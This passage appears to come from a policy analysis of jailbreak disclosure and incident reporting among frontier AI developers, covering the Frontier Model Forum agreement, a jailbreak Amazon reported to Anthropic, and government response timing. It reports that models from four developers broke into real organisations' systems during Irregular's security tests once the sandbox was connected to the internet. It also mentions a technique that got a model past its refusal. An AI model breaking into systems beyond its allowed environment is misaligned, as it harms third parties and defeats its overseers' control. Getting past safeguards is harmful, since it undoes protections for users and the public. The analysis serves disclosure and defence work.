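In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as voluntary and restricted to members. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, as well as threats from attackers and dangerous new abilities. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

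The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 says that members have since shared entire collections of jailbreaks. A developer can try these jailbreaks on its own model and fix any weakness before an attacker finds it. The Forum says the shared information has improved its members' safety and security, but does not say how many jailbreaks they exchanged, how quickly they shared them or how many models they fixed as a result.

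The agreement also restricts how members use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, lists permitted uses such as improving safeguards, testing models and detecting attacks. If Google learned of a jailbreak in Claude, it could use the information to train Gemini's defences but presumably not in a sales presentation. Without such limits, a company would have good reason to hide its weaknesses from competitors.

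Amazon and Anthropic are two of the Forum's six members. Its director, Meserole, told Congress on 4 June that the members had set up their information-sharing system, so Amazon could have used it when it reported its finding to Anthropic a week later. Anthropic does not mention the Forum in its account of the case, so Amazon may have contacted Anthropic directly.

The Forum's members do not include the Chinese developers or SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had hundreds of universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test. In February the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies and to build channels to governments where needed. Until it shares information with those companies, five of Anthropic's competitors could learn of a jailbreak that works on both Claude and Grok without SpaceXAI being told.

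The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting. It argues that near misses are generally better suited to voluntary channels, because companies will share less if each warning can trigger a legal duty. Broad reporting rules could also overwhelm regulators with minor cases. These concerns are reasonable, but the Forum's member companies would also have the most to report. Regulators could address both concerns by requiring reports only of severe jailbreaks and promising not to treat a report made promptly as an admission of fault.

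### Irregular and its four customers

An incident at one partner can involve several developers. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests run by the company Irregular. These were not jailbreaks, since nobody had tricked the models past their safeguards. OpenAI said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet, although its models had been told they were in a simulation.

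*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the four developers about the incidents in late July, but they disclosed them separately over the next seven weeks. Google was the last, confirming in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' incidents were part of the same issue.

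The separate announcements at first gave the public the impression that several AI companies were losing control of their models. Constantin argues that a single misconfigured test environment is better evidence of how the companies managed a supplier. Both readings are partly right, since the common cause makes it wrong to count four independent failures, but the models still broke into real systems once the barrier was missing.

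All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they had an established way to share information. It is unclear whether they did so, or whether the agreement covers a supplier's faulty test environment. A single joint announcement would have given the public a more accurate picture, but it would have required the slowest company to move faster or the others to wait for it.

The same problem could arise with a jailbreak. If Irregular found a technique that worked on all four companies' models, each developer might see only a weakness in its own safeguards, while Irregular would know it was widespread. If one developer published the details before the other three had fixed the weakness, attackers could use the technique on their models. A testing company that serves several developers therefore needs a shared publication date and contracts that let it tell each developer which others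 are affected.

California's legal thresholds for reporting are so high that even these break-ins may not have required a report. No deaths or injuries are known, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. If unauthorised access to real companies' systems may not count as a critical safety incident, a jailbreak that a researcher has only demonstrated falls well short of one.

### Should a partner go straight to the government?

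Going straight to the government is most justified when attackers are already using a jailbreak. A developer can repair its model, but officials can warn banks, hospitals and power companies to look for break-ins. They can also contact other developers whose models may have the same weakness, including those outside the Forum. Waiting for the developer to finish its assessment could delay these warnings by days, when even a few hours matter.

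A partner may also doubt that the developer will act. If a report of a serious jailbreak gets only an automated reply, as the 2025 email to xAI did, telling a government is reasonable even if nobody has misused the technique yet.

In less urgent cases, the developer is usually better placed to establish the facts because it can reproduce the jailbreak, compare the answers with those of an unguarded model and search stored traffic for signs of misuse. In June the government issued its directive the day after it heard of Amazon's finding, before the two-week review of the evidence. Officials might have chosen a milder response if they had seen the review's results first.

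The Frontier Model Forum also warns that mandatory reports will be unreliable if the deadline assumes the company has already found the cause. An early notice can avoid this by separating what the finder observed from what it suspects. For example, Amazon could have reported that Fable 5 repaired flawed code after refusing to search it, without claiming that the technique unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities.

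Another reason to tell the developer first is that it can block one technique while leaving the rest of the model available. The government has less precise tools, and its order in June led Anthropic to withdraw both models from every user. But the developer may do too little, so telling it first makes sense only if the finder can then go to the government.

Amazon, Anthropic and the administration all had conflicts of interest in June, so no neutral party would have judged the finding, whether the developer or the government was told first. Giving both the same written evidence, instead of the verbal evidence Anthropic complained about, would make it harder for any party to exaggerate or minimise a finding.

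Anthropic probably had Amazon's finding for two days at most before officials heard of it. For a jailbreak that nobody appears to be using, a deadline of about 72 hours for telling officials would be a sensible compromise. It would give the developer time to reproduce the result and make basic comparisons, but not enough time to suppress it. If attackers were already using the jailbreak, or lives were at risk, the partner should tell the developer and officials at once.

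Partners would also need protection if they went to the government. LawAI points out that California's law does not protect companies that evaluate models from retaliation for making reports. A testing company that told the state about a jailbreak of a customer's model could therefore lose its contract, and perhaps future work with other developers. Amazon was less exposed to retaliation because Anthropic depends on it for computing power and sales.

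Most finders also lack direct access to the Treasury secretary. The executive order does not name an office to receive jailbreak reports, and California's public reporting system is meant for critical safety incidents. CAISI would be a natural choice to receive the reports because it already tests developers' safeguards and could check a finding before other agencies decided whether to act.
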